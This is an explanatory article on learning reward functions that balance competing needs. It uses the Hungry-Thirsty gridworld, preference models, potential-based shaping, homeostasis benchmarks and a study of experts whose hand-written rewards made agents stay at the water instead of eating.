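# Multi-objective reward learning: testing whether learned rewards capture competing needs

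## Reward learning and competing needs

Reward learning infers a reward function, the numerical objective an artificial agent pursues, from data such as a person's preferences or demonstrations. It is part of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The main reason to learn the reward is that engineers usually write it by hand and often get it wrong for complicated tasks. Getting it right is harder when the agent has several needs (conditions it must keep satisfied) and attending to one takes time from another.

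An agent that has to both eat and drink is about the simplest case of competing needs. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced an example that later researchers have reused, the Hungry-Thirsty domain. It is a small grid in which food and water lie in different corners and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. If someone infers a reward for this agent from data, there are at least three reasonable definitions of what it means for that reward to capture both needs, and a reward can satisfy one of them while failing another.

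### States, rewards and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment: here, the square it occupies, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. An action is something the agent can do there (move one square, eat, drink), and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to the step that leads from state s, by action a, to state s′. A trajectory is a sequence of such steps. Its return G is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinking the later ones:

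G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a meal worth 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy, and the value of a state is the expected return from that state onward.

Since training maximises the return, a small recurring reward can outweigh a large one-time reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.3 on every step forever gives a return of 30.

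In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran the Hungry-Thirsty domain in episodes of 200 steps. They judged agents by the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, a task metric separate from the reward. The reward could be any four numbers, one for each state, always listed below in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. Written as a reward, the task metric is (0, 0, 1, 1). Thirst affects this metric only because a thirsty agent cannot eat.

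### Where a learned reward comes from

The most popular source is pairwise preferences. A person sees two trajectories, or short segments of them, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into a reward, researchers need an assumption about how the person chooses, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B rises with A's advantage in return:

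P(A preferred to B) = exp(βG(A)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B)))

The constant β sets how reliably the person picks the trajectory with the higher return. With β = 1, if A has a return of 3 and B a return of 2, the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. A gap of 3 raises that to 95%, and equal returns give 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both returns doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting adjusts the reward to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The usual penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. In the first example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

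Rewards can also be learned from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator acted more or less optimally for some unknown reward, and looks for a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application, a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters. Its developers fitted it to 110 million trips to recover how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved a measure of global route quality by 16–24%.

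Researchers can also search for the reward that scores best on a measure of success, without asking a person to judge individual trajectories. Singh and his co-authors tested 3,240 candidate rewards this way. They trained simulated agents on each candidate, counted the steps on which the agents were not hungry over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and kept the reward with the highest average, (−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5). Although the measure of success ignored thirst, this reward penalised hungry agents more per step if they were also thirsty.

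### Rewards with more than one number

The rewards so far are scalar, with one number per step. A vector reward has one number per objective, so a step in which the agent eats but stays thirsty might yield (1, 0). The return is also a vector. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, learn vector rewards from several teachers with conflicting preferences, arguing that combining the objectives into one number hides the trade-off the agent is supposed to manage.

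The table gives invented figures for four policies in a 200-step episode. Its last three columns show scalarisation, which converts a vector into one number, here by a weighted sum.

| Policy | Steps not hungry | Steps not thirsty | Equal weights | Weight 0.8 on hunger | Weight 0.8 on thirst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle between food and water | 60 | 110 | 85 | **70** | 100 |
| Shuttle, but linger at the water | 40 | 150 | **95** | 62 | 128 |
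| Stay at the water | 0 | 180 | 90 | 36 | **144** |
| Wander | 35 | 100 | 67.5 | 48 | 87 |

Wandering is worse than shuttling on both objectives, so no sensible weighting would select it. The other three policies make up the Pareto front, meaning that none of them can be improved on one objective without a loss on the other. Which of the three is best depends on the weights. When most of the weight is on thirst, the best policy produces an agent that never eats.

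A person asked to compare shuttling with staying at the water might reasonably decline to choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) call this answer incomparability and treat it as information about a conflict between objectives. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent incomparability because it allows only a preference for one option or the other.

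### Why different rewards produce the same behaviour

It would be convenient if one could check a learned reward by comparing it, number by number, with the correct one. Unfortunately there is no single correct one. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the best policy where it was. There is also a much less obvious change that does no harm, potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and add the discounted change in potential to every step:

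R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the return, the potential of each intermediate state appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result after T steps as G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent's policy does not affect the starting state s₀, and the final state's term shrinks to zero in an endless task with bounded Φ. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains optimal.

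For thirst, for example, let Φ be 1 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is, with γ = 0.9. A thirsty agent that drinks now receives an extra reward of 0.9. Each further step without thirst subtracts 0.1, and becoming thirsty again subtracts 1. If the agent drinks, goes one more step without thirst and then becomes thirsty, the discounted extra rewards sum to 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.81 = 0. The agent gets an immediate signal that water is useful, but it gains nothing by drinking over and over. By contrast, with a plain bonus of 1 for every step without thirst, an agent that stays at the water forever collects a return of 10 from the bonus alone.

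The cancellation applies to the total return, not to each step. With Φ = −1 everywhere and the same discount, every step adds 0.1 to the reward, but the discounted total of these additions is 1 whatever the agent does, so it gains nothing by delaying. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement on this point. In finite episodes, some of the last state's potential can remain in the return. After 200 steps at γ = 0.99, about 13% of it is left, which is enough to change a close decision. The usual remedy is to set Φ to zero in states that end an episode.

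Ng, Harada and Russell proved the original result in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also showed that, apart from positive scaling, any other change to the reward may produce a worse policy unless one knows more about the environment. In a known environment, more changes are harmless, since any reward works if it leaves the best actions in each state unchanged.

How much of this ambiguity remains depends on the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives the remaining ambiguity for the common data sources, assuming unlimited data and a person who behaves exactly as the model supposes. Demonstrations by an optimal agent determine the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories cannot rule out a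 form of potential-based shaping, while comparisons of fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible step. Error-prone comparisons carry more information than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes reveals how far apart two returns are, whereas a person who always picks the higher return reveals only their order. Real people give a limited number of answers and do not follow the model exactly, so these results are an upper limit on what can be recovered from them.

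### Three senses of capturing a need

A reward can capture a need in three senses. In the behavioural sense, the reward's optimal policy meets the need. This is the sense that matters to anyone about to deploy the agent, and one tests it by computing the policy and watching what it does. In the ranking sense, the reward orders trajectories as a person who cares about the need would. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). In the third sense, the reward contains a readable component for the need. If the need is thirst, for example, one can test this by holding hunger fixed, switching thirst on and off, and checking whether the reward changes in the right direction.

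The task metric, (0, 0, 1, 1), passes the behavioural test by construction, since its optimal policy goes to the water when thirsty and to the food otherwise. But it has no component for thirst, because switching thirst on and off doesn't change the reward. Whether it passes the ranking test depends on whose preferences the test uses. If two trajectories have 60 meals each, but one has 40 thirsty steps and the other has 90, both get the same total reward (leaving discounting aside). Someone who minds thirst for its own sake would prefer the one with 40.

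Even the conclusion about behaviour assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy. Rewards of this form did very poorly with the learning agents that Singh and colleagues used, but Booth and colleagues found that (0, 0, 1, 1) was the best of 107 rewards for two other learning algorithms. It seems better to use the optimal policy to judge which behaviour a reward favours, and to assess ease of learning separately.

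Booth and her co-authors found the opposite failure when they asked 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience to design a reward for the domain. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and relieving thirst mattered more than relieving hunger. They submitted −1.0 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1.0 for being neither. These values reflect both needs, since relieving thirst adds 1.3 or 1.35 depending on hunger, and relieving hunger adds 0.65 or 0.7 depending on thirst. But the participant had ranked single states, and because the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. The hungry agent collects 0.3 on every step there, while a trip to the food risks the −1.0 for being hungry and thirsty on the way back.

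Sometimes the failure appears only in certain layouts. Another participant's reward, (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0), produces the right behaviour when food and water are in adjacent corners, but its optimal policy leaves the agent hungry and not thirsty when they are in opposite corners.

A learned reward can also agree with a person's comparisons and still lead to bad behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this using three states. The starting state has a reward of 0, the intermediate state has a reward of −1, and the goal has a larger positive reward M, after which the agent starts again. The comparisons are between single transitions, and they reflect what a state leads to as well as its own reward. The reward that fits them best then equals the value function plus a constant. If M is 10 and each attempt to leave the starting state succeeds half the time, the best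 policy receives an average reward of 2.25 per step. The optimal policy for the fitted reward stays in the intermediate state and receives −1 per step. The same mistake can happen with water in the gridworld. A person shown short clips may favour the one in which the agent reaches the water, because a meal will follow, and a reward fitted to that choice can end up rewarding the agent for staying there.

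Potential-based shaping makes readable reward components hard to trust. Adding the thirst potential from the earlier example to (0, 0, 1, 1) gives a reward that adds 0.9 for a drink and subtracts 1 for becoming thirsty, which a reader would probably take as concern for thirst. In an endless task, this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so no number of optimal demonstrations can distinguish the two rewards.

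## Choosing or building a test environment

The environment determines which failures of a learned reward a test can reveal. If food and water are side by side, an agent can meet both needs under almost any sensible reward, so its success is weak evidence that the learned reward is right.

### The rules of the Hungry-Thirsty domain

Singh and colleagues built the domain to illustrate how evolution might produce a reward for something that helps an animal only indirectly. Barriers divide a 6-by-6 grid into four 3-by-3 rooms, with gaps for the agent to pass through. Food and water are in corners picked at random for each agent and fixed for its lifetime, and neither runs out. The agent has six actions: move north, south, east or west, eat, and drink. Moves sometimes fail and leave it where it was. It can eat only at the food and drink only at the water.

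A meal relieves hunger for only one step. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each later step, so the relief lasts ten steps on average. The agent can't eat while thirsty, so it can't stay at the food indefinitely. It also can't stock up on water, because drinking more doesn't lower the chance of becoming thirsty on the next step.

Booth and colleagues kept these rules for the two needs in their 200-step episodes and added a smaller grid of 4 by 4 squares. As a formula, their task metric for a trajectory τ is

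M(τ) = Σₜ 1(the agent is not hungry at step t), for t = 1 to 200,

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since a meal relieves hunger for exactly one step, M is in effect the number of meals. The agent observes its own square and whether it is hungry and thirsty, which makes 64 possible states in the smaller grid and 144 in the larger one. It doesn't observe how much time remains, so it may set off for water when it is too late to get back for another meal.

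The domain's main practical advantage is its small number of states. Researchers can calculate the best policy to any precision they like, and training takes little computation. This let Booth and her co-authors test 5,196 different rewards, training ten agents on each with Q-learning. This algorithm estimates the value of every action in every state and updates the estimates from experience.

Other researchers have reused the domain with small changes. *LiveTune* (2023), which presents a tool for adjusting parameters during training, uses the 4 by 4 grid and the same metric. In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), the agent receives a reward of 1 for eating and becomes thirsty after a period without drinking, and training lasts four million steps. Scores from these versions are not comparable with each other or with the original's meal counts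 over 75,000-step lifetimes. Published results on the domain should therefore include the grid size, the thirst rule, the episode length and the positions of food and water.

### Thirst as a means to eating

If a researcher deleted the rule that a thirsty agent cannot eat, the best agent would get a perfect score by going to the food, staying there and never drinking again.

Thirst has no correct weight of its own in this domain, so a method can be wrong only about how much drinking the agent needs in order to eat. Singh and his co-authors measured this for their Q-learning agents. They defined a reward's thirst penalty as its value for being only hungry minus its value for being both hungry and thirsty. Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. The rewards that did better than the best one that ignored thirst all had positive penalties in a narrow range around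 that peak. Some of the other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents ate too rarely.

The value of 0.04 depends as much on that learning algorithm as on the domain. A planner that computes the optimal policy needs no thirst penalty, so a method that learns a penalty of zero may have either missed the need entirely or recovered the task metric exactly.

Deleting the rule that thirst blocks eating would separate two kinds of reward that look alike in the standard domain. The optimal agent would stop drinking if the reward made water useful only for getting food, but would keep returning to the water if the reward included a large enough bonus for not being thirsty. The correct reward depends on what the person who supplied the preferences cares about, and one that perfectly captures a dislike of thirst may score low on the standard metric.

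### Environments in which every need counts

Other gridworlds score each need separately. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) introduced eight main benchmarks based on homeostasis, the tendency of living things to keep quantities such as body temperature within a healthy range. The benchmarks extend AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from Google DeepMind.

Food-Drink Homeostasis is the benchmark closest to Hungry-Thirsty. Its agent has internal levels of food and water and can observe both. The environment keeps six scores, three each for food and drink: a positive score, a penalty when the level falls below a lower threshold, and a penalty when it rises above an upper one. Eating more does not reduce the penalty for lack of water, and overeating is penalized even if the agent has nothing better to do.

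One further version adds gold coins and another adds both gold and silver coins, which the agent can collect without limit. For these versions, Pihlakas provides an optional scoring rule with diminishing returns, so each extra coin of one kind is worth less than the one before. For example, if the score for each metal were the square root of the number of coins, 16 gold coins and no silver would score 4, while eight of each would score about 5.7. An agent that collects only the nearer metal then does worse than one that collects both.

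Two other benchmarks involve renewable and shared resources. In Food Sustainability, food regrows more slowly when little is left and never regrows once it is all gone. In Food Sharing, two agents depend on a single food tile that only one can use at a time, and an agent earns a cooperation score whenever it lets the other eat.

Pihlakas tested three standard learning algorithms. DQN estimates the value of each action with a neural network, while PPO and A2C adjust a policy directly. Each algorithm ran 100 times on every benchmark, with about a million training steps per run. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, which chose actions from a text description of the grid. For comparison, he included an agent that acts at random and one that follows handwritten rules. The table gives average scores on test layouts that differ from the training layouts. The scores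 for the three learning algorithms come from their simplest network design, which was usually among the better ones.

| Benchmark | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, unbounded | 0.85 | 19.88 | 6.14 | 0.62 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food Homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.29 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −184.54 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
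| Food-Drink with gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −182.92 | −183.50 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| Food-Drink with gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −182.58 | −183.42 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| Food Sustainability | 9.04 | 1.03 | 4.67 | 1.66 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

DQN and GPT-4o-mini matched the handwritten rules when more food was always better. Once food had an upper and a lower limit, they did about as badly as the random agent. With two needs, every learning agent scored slightly below random. The handwritten rules scored well on the same benchmarks, so the tasks are solvable.

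The table shows that an agent can fail on competing needs even when it trains on the correct rewards. A researcher who trained DQN in this setting on a learned reward and saw it do badly would therefore learn almost nothing about the reward. The results don't show that these algorithms can't balance needs, because a million steps may be too few, and the averages don't distinguish starving from overeating, since both penalties enter the same total. The GPT-4o-mini figures come from one training episode and one test episode per benchmark, and much stronger language models now exist.

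On the Sustainability benchmark, the random agent came first because it took so long to find any food that food had time to spread over the map. The handwritten agent, whose rules ignored regrowth, did worse than every learning agent in the table. The best achievable score will be unknown until someone writes a good policy for this benchmark.

Low scores in a grid can also be hard to interpret, because the agent may have failed either to find its way around or to balance its needs. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas (2025) and a co-author removed the grid and gave language models long text-only tasks, including keeping one or several quantities near a target and balancing unbounded objectives. Models that failed typically did well at first, then began to maximise a quantity they were supposed to hold steady, and usually did not recover. They still had plenty of room in their context windows, so simple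 forgetting is an unlikely cause.

### Multi-objective control tasks

Much of the research on learning rewards for several objectives uses simulated machines instead of grids. The tasks Adikari and colleagues chose are typical. In MO-LunarLander, a spacecraft has to reach a landing pad, and its reward has four components: progress towards the pad, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel, and the final landing or crash. MO-Hopper is a one-legged robot rewarded for speed, jump height and low energy use. MO-Cheetah is a running robot rewarded only for speed and low energy use.

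These tasks show whether a method works beyond a handful of states. The learned reward is a neural network that has to generalise to positions and speeds it was not trained on, and in Hopper and Cheetah the actions are continuous too. Each objective also matters separately, so there is a real Pareto front to recover. Such tasks are easy to build by adding a second objective to an existing task, as Adikari and his co-authors did when they added an effort penalty to a task where a robot arm closes a drawer.

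The control tasks don't represent needs well. A hungry agent can eat enough, but the cheetah always gets more reward for running faster, and it has no internal resource that runs down while it pursues another objective. Researchers also can't find the optimal policy, so they use an agent trained on the true rewards instead. Each training run takes three to five hours with a graphics processor, which is too long to try thousands of rewards.

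The amount of conflict also needs checking, because it depends on weights the researchers choose. Adikari and his co-authors used two simulated teachers per task. They describe one LunarLander teacher as favouring precise, stable landings and the other as favouring fuel economy. But in the weights they list, both teachers have 0.6 for progress towards the pad and 0.05 for the final landing, and they differ only in which engine's fuel matters more. One policy could probably satisfy both fairly well. A simple check is to train a separate agent for each teacher and see how badly it does by the other teacher's standard.

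### Design choices and the failures they expose

The designer of an environment has to decide whether each need is a means or an end. If thirst is only a means, there is an objectively right amount of drinking, and the environment exposes rewards that overvalue an intermediate step, such as one that keeps the agent at the water. If thirst is an end, the environment exposes rewards that lead the agent to neglect the harder need because meeting the easier one earns more. The second design requires someone to decide how much each need is worth, and reasonable people may choose different weights. A designer can adapt the Hungry-Thirsty domain for this purpose by changing only its metric, to a weighted sum of the steps without hunger and the steps without thirst.

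Bounded needs can reveal a learned reward that overvalues consumption. A reward that treats food as good in any quantity produces the same behaviour as a correct one while the agent is underfed, so the error shows only when the agent has had enough. The Hungry-Thirsty domain can't reveal this error, because hunger returns after one step and excess drinking only wastes time. Unbounded objectives help test for a different failure, in which gains that can grow without limit outweigh a need that can only be met or unmet. Detecting this failure requires a score for each objective. GPT-4o-mini's total in the Pihlakas benchmarks was about 16 points higher with gold than without it, which could mean either that it ate and drank better or that it only collected coins.

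It also matters who can see the agent's internal state. In both families of gridworld the agent observes its own needs, which is the sensible starting point because a researcher can then change one need and hold everything else fixed. Hiding a need exposes rewards that are tied to a place. Suppose people prefer clips in which a thirsty agent drinks, and the model trained on their choices is given the agent's position but not its thirst. The model can only credit the water's square, so its reward favours standing there whether or not the agent is thirsty. The people comparing the clips also need to see the internal state, because a video of a dot moving around a grid doesn't show whether the agent is thirsty.

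The distance between resources controls how strongly the needs compete, and we can calculate this effect in the Hungry-Thirsty domain. Suppose every move succeeds and the agent heads back to the water as soon as it becomes thirsty. If the food is d steps from the water, an agent that has just drunk reaches the food without becoming thirsty with probability 0.9ᵈ. Once there, it eats ten meals on average before thirst returns, so each round trip yields an average of 10 × 0.9ᵈ meals. On average, the trip takes one step for the drink, ten steps until thirst returns, and 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵈ) steps for the walk back, or 21 − 10 × 0.9ᵈ steps in total. The table applies these formulas to the shortest and longest distances that Booth and her co-authors give for the two grids.

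| Distance from water to food | Chance of arriving without thirst | Meals per 200 steps | Steps without thirst per 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (shortest, 4 by 4) | 73% | 106 | 146 |
| 5 (shortest, 6 by 6) | 59% | 78 | 132 |
| 9 (longest, 4 by 4) | 39% | 45 | 117 |
| 16 (longest, 6 by 6) | 19% | 19 | 104 |

These are long-run averages for the best eating strategy, so a meal count is hard to interpret without knowing the layout. A count of 45 is close to the best possible when the distance is nine steps, but poor when it is three.

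Distance can also reverse which behaviour a reward favours. An agent that never leaves the water never eats and has about 182 steps without thirst. If a reward gives equal weight to a step without hunger and a step without thirst, that agent earns about 182. Shuttling between food and water earns 252 at a distance of three but only 162 at a distance of nine. This is probably why the expert's reward that worked in adjacent corners failed in opposite ones. An environment with only short distances would not have exposed the error.

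Researchers should therefore hold some layouts out of training and choose them deliberately. There are 12 ways to place food and water in different corners, and in eight of them the corners are adjacent. If the test layouts are random, a reward that fails in every opposite-corner layout can still pass two-thirds of the tests. It is better to report results for the two groups separately, or to learn the reward from adjacent-corner layouts and test it on opposite-corner ones.

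Held-out layouts also expose agents that have memorised a route. In Food Sharing, DQN with the simplest network averaged −81.79 when Pihlakas changed the layouts between training and testing, and −5.50 when he kept one layout throughout. But the policy and the learned reward can each fail to generalise. To find out which did, one has to train or compute a new policy in the new layout while holding the learned reward fixed. If the new policy behaves well, the reward was sound and the old policy had memorised its surroundings.

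Averages over many runs can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas saw cases where DQN performed notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. Those failures may matter more than the average for an agent that has to stay alive.

The easiest of these decisions is to use an environment whose true reward is known. Researchers can then generate as many preferences as they like, hide the true reward from the learner and compare the learned reward with it afterwards, as Adikari and his co-authors do. They can also train an agent on the true reward to see how well it does, which exposes training failures that would otherwise look like failures of reward learning.

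Environments with a known reward are less realistic. Booth and her co-authors acknowledge that in many real tasks a true metric is hard to write down, and their method would not readily apply there. Simulated teachers compute their answers from the known reward, so they don't make errors that people may make, such as overlooking that the agent is thirsty or judging a clip by its last few steps. An environment with a known reward can show that a method fails under favourable conditions, but success there doesn't show how well the method would work with human judgements.

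## Working out which rewards serve both needs

To judge a learned reward, a tester must first work out which rewards are valid. The Hungry-Thirsty domain has many valid rewards. A reward is valid in one layout if its optimal policy gets as many meals there as the best possible policy, and valid overall if it is valid in every layout. A hand calculation shows what separates the valid rewards from most of the invalid ones, and a computer can then check any particular reward.

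### Travelling or staying

We write the reward as (a, b, c, d), where a is the reward when the agent is hungry and thirsty, b when it is only hungry, c when it is only thirsty and d when it is neither. We compare the average reward per step of two behaviours over a long run, ignoring discounting and assuming that every move succeeds. A travelling agent walks towards the food whenever it isn't thirsty, eats until thirst returns and walks back to drink. A staying agent never leaves the water and drinks whenever it becomes thirsty.

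After a drink, the staying agent has ten steps without thirst on average. It is still hungry, so each is worth b. Then thirst returns and the agent spends one step hungry and thirsty, worth a, while it drinks again. The cycle lasts 11 steps, so staying earns on average

(10b + a) / 11

For travelling, take the round trip from the earlier meal count, with the food L steps from the water. Adding up the chances that the agent is still free of thirst after 0, 1, 2 and so on up to L − 1 steps gives the expected number of thirst-free steps on the way out:

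m = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᴸ⁻¹ = 10(1 − 0.9ᴸ)

Each of these steps is worth b. The agent spends the other 10 − m thirst-free steps eating, each worth d, and then m steps walking back and one step drinking, all worth a. Over the whole trip of 11 + m steps, travelling earns an average of

[mb + (10 − m)d + (m + 1)a] / (11 + m)

The formula omits c because an agent is thirsty but not hungry for at most one step per trip, when thirst returns right after a meal. The formula counts that step as hungry and thirsty, and counts the agent's arrival at the food, when the agent is still hungry, as a step with neither need. Correcting both adds 0.9ᴸ(b + c − a − d) to the total for each trip and changes the averages in the table below by less than 0.003.

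The expert's reward, (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0), worked in adjacent corners and failed in opposite ones. With this reward, staying earns (5 − 0.05)/11 = 0.45 per step. At a distance of three steps, m is 2.71 and travelling earns (1.36 + 7.29 − 0.19)/13.71, about 0.62, which is more than staying. At nine steps, m is 6.13 and travelling earns (3.06 + 3.87 − 0.36)/17.13, about 0.38, which is less.

The table repeats the calculation for the other expert's reward, for the task metric, and for the shortest and longest distances in both grids. Bold marks the cases where travelling earns more than staying.

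| Reward | Staying | Travelling, 3 steps | 5 steps | 9 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.45 | **0.62** | **0.51** | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| (−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0) | 0.18 | **0.32** | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | **0.53** | **0.39** | **0.23** | **0.10** |

Setting the travelling average above the staying average and rearranging gives a condition that is easier to use:

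0.9ᴸ(d − b) > (10/11)(1 − 0.9ᴸ)(b − a)

The left side is the gain from relieving hunger, d − b, multiplied by the chance of reaching the food without becoming thirsty. The right side is the thirst penalty, b − a, multiplied by the chance of becoming thirsty on the way and by 10/11. If the thirst penalty is positive, the gain has to be more than 0.34 times the penalty at three steps, 0.63 times at five, 1.44 times at nine and 4.0 times at sixteen.

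The task metric has no thirst penalty, so travelling is the better choice at any distance, however small the chance of reaching the food without becoming thirsty. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found, (−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5), has a small thirst penalty of 0.04, and its d − b is almost 13 times as large. The ratio of d − b to the thirst penalty is only 0.91 for the first expert's reward and 0.54 for the second's. Under the first expert's reward, the optimal agent therefore sets out only if it has at least a 50% chance of reaching the food without becoming thirsty, which limits it to six steps. Under the second expert's reward, it needs a chance of about 63%, which limits it to four.

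Booth and colleagues don't name the layout in which the second expert's optimal policy is to stay at the water. In the calculation, staying is optimal at distances of five steps or more, while travelling is better at three steps. With discounted returns, travelling is still better at three steps when γ = 0.8, but staying is better when γ = 0.5. Knox gives a minimal example of the same effect in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. An agent repeatedly chooses between a loop that gives a reward of 1 immediately and a loop that gives a reward of 2 one step later, and its best choice switches at γ = 0.5. Whether a reward is valid therefore depends on the discount factor.

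### Checking every policy with value iteration

The comparison can miss other behaviours. Under the reward (0.5, 0, 0, 1), for example, travelling to food nine steps away earns more per step than staying (about 0.4 against about 0.05), but never drinking earns more than either (0.5).

Value iteration considers every possible policy. It starts by giving every state a value of zero, then sweeps through the states again and again, updating each one:

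V(s) ← the highest expected value, over all actions, of R + γV(s′)

With the task metric and γ = 0.99, the first sweep gives a value of 1 to every state where the agent isn't hungry. The second gives 0.99 to a hungry agent that is standing at the food and isn't thirsty, because it can eat. The third gives about 0.88 to the same agent one square from the food, because it needs one more step and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on the way. Each further sweep extends positive values to states one step further from eating, until even a thirsty agent far from the water has a positive value. The optimal policy then takes the action with the highest expected value in each state.

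Booth and colleagues used this algorithm to test each expert's reward in each of the 12 layouts. They computed one policy from (0, 0, 1, 1) with γ = 0.99 and another from the expert's reward with the expert's own discount factor. Both agents ran for 100 test episodes with a fixed random seed, which limits the effect of luck. A reward was valid in a layout if the two agents had the same average number of steps without hunger. They said a reward "encodes the task" if it was valid in all 12.

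Comparing meals rather than actions makes sense because several routes to the food may be equally short. It also lets shaped or rescaled versions of a valid reward pass the test in principle.

In practice, rescaling rewards can make the algorithm stop too early. The sweeps end once no value changes by more than a fixed threshold, which was 0.01 in this study. If the task metric were divided by 200, the first sweep would change no value by more than 0.005, so the algorithm would stop before any value had spread from the food to the squares around it. Learned rewards can come out at any scale, so a tester should first rescale them to a common range or set the threshold in proportion to their size. A looser threshold is also riskier when two policies are nearly equal, because at γ = 0.99, a last change of 0.01 can leave an error of almost 1 in a state's value.

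As an alternative to testing candidates, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) provide algorithms that construct a reward from a description of the desired task, such as a set of acceptable behaviours. They also prove that, for some tasks, no reward based only on the current state and action exists. The Hungry-Thirsty domain doesn't have this problem, since its task metric is itself a reward of this form.

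### What happened when experts wrote the reward

Experts who know the goal might be expected to do well, since the task metric is a valid reward. Booth and colleagues recruited 30 participants from four US research universities, and more than half were PhD students. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and to train agents while thinking aloud. The instructions stated that the goal was to eat as much as possible. After each training run, participants could see the number of meals per episode, the return under their own reward and a map of where the agent spent its time. Each participant received $40, and those whose submissions produced the ten best agents received another $10.

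The first 12 participants used the 6 by 6 grid. They struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 the smaller grid. The table shows how many submitted rewards passed the value-iteration test.

| Grid | Participants | Valid with adjacent corners | Valid with opposite corners, farthest apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 by 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

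The other 16 participants (53%) submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. The lower pass rate on the larger grid fits the calculation, since a trip of 16 steps requires a much larger gap between d and b than a trip of nine. But with such small groups, the difference between the grids could also be due to chance.

Participants would have struggled to notice the fault by watching their agents. Of the 16 faulty rewards, 11 worked when food and water were in adjacent corners. The notebook chose a new layout at random for each training run, so each run had a two-thirds chance of using such a layout. A poor result in a harder layout could also have come from the algorithm, its settings or the distance itself. The plot of the participant's own return would not have helped either, because it can rise steadily while the agent learns to stay at the water.

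Because the prize depended on how well an agent learned, it also gave participants a reason to care more about training than about validity. That may explain why 97% of them added rewards intended to guide learning, even though every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. The study therefore shows what experts do under ordinary working conditions, but it doesn't necessarily show that they can't write a valid reward when asked for one. The later *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* instead asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made rewards for the same domain.

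### Why rating states goes wrong

Booth and colleagues analysed notes on what participants said and found that 83% had set values by judging how good each state seemed. (The share of rewards valid in adjacent corners is also 83%, by coincidence.) Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. The researchers concluded that participants produced invalid rewards mainly because they neglected accumulation.

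That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on interpreting what participants said, and the study had no comparison group that was taught about accumulation. Rating states also can't be enough on its own to cause failure. If 25 of the 30 participants rated states and 14 submitted valid rewards, at least nine did both.

The travel-or-stay condition explains why the habit sometimes works. Rating the states ranks them, but the optimal policy depends on how far apart their rewards are. The reward (−0.1, 0, −0.05, 1) ranks the states in the same order as the second expert's reward, but it makes travelling better than staying at all four distances in the table. A designer can't tell from the ranking that the thirst penalty should be small. One participant who was rating states this way said they would give being thirsty only some arbitrary small value.

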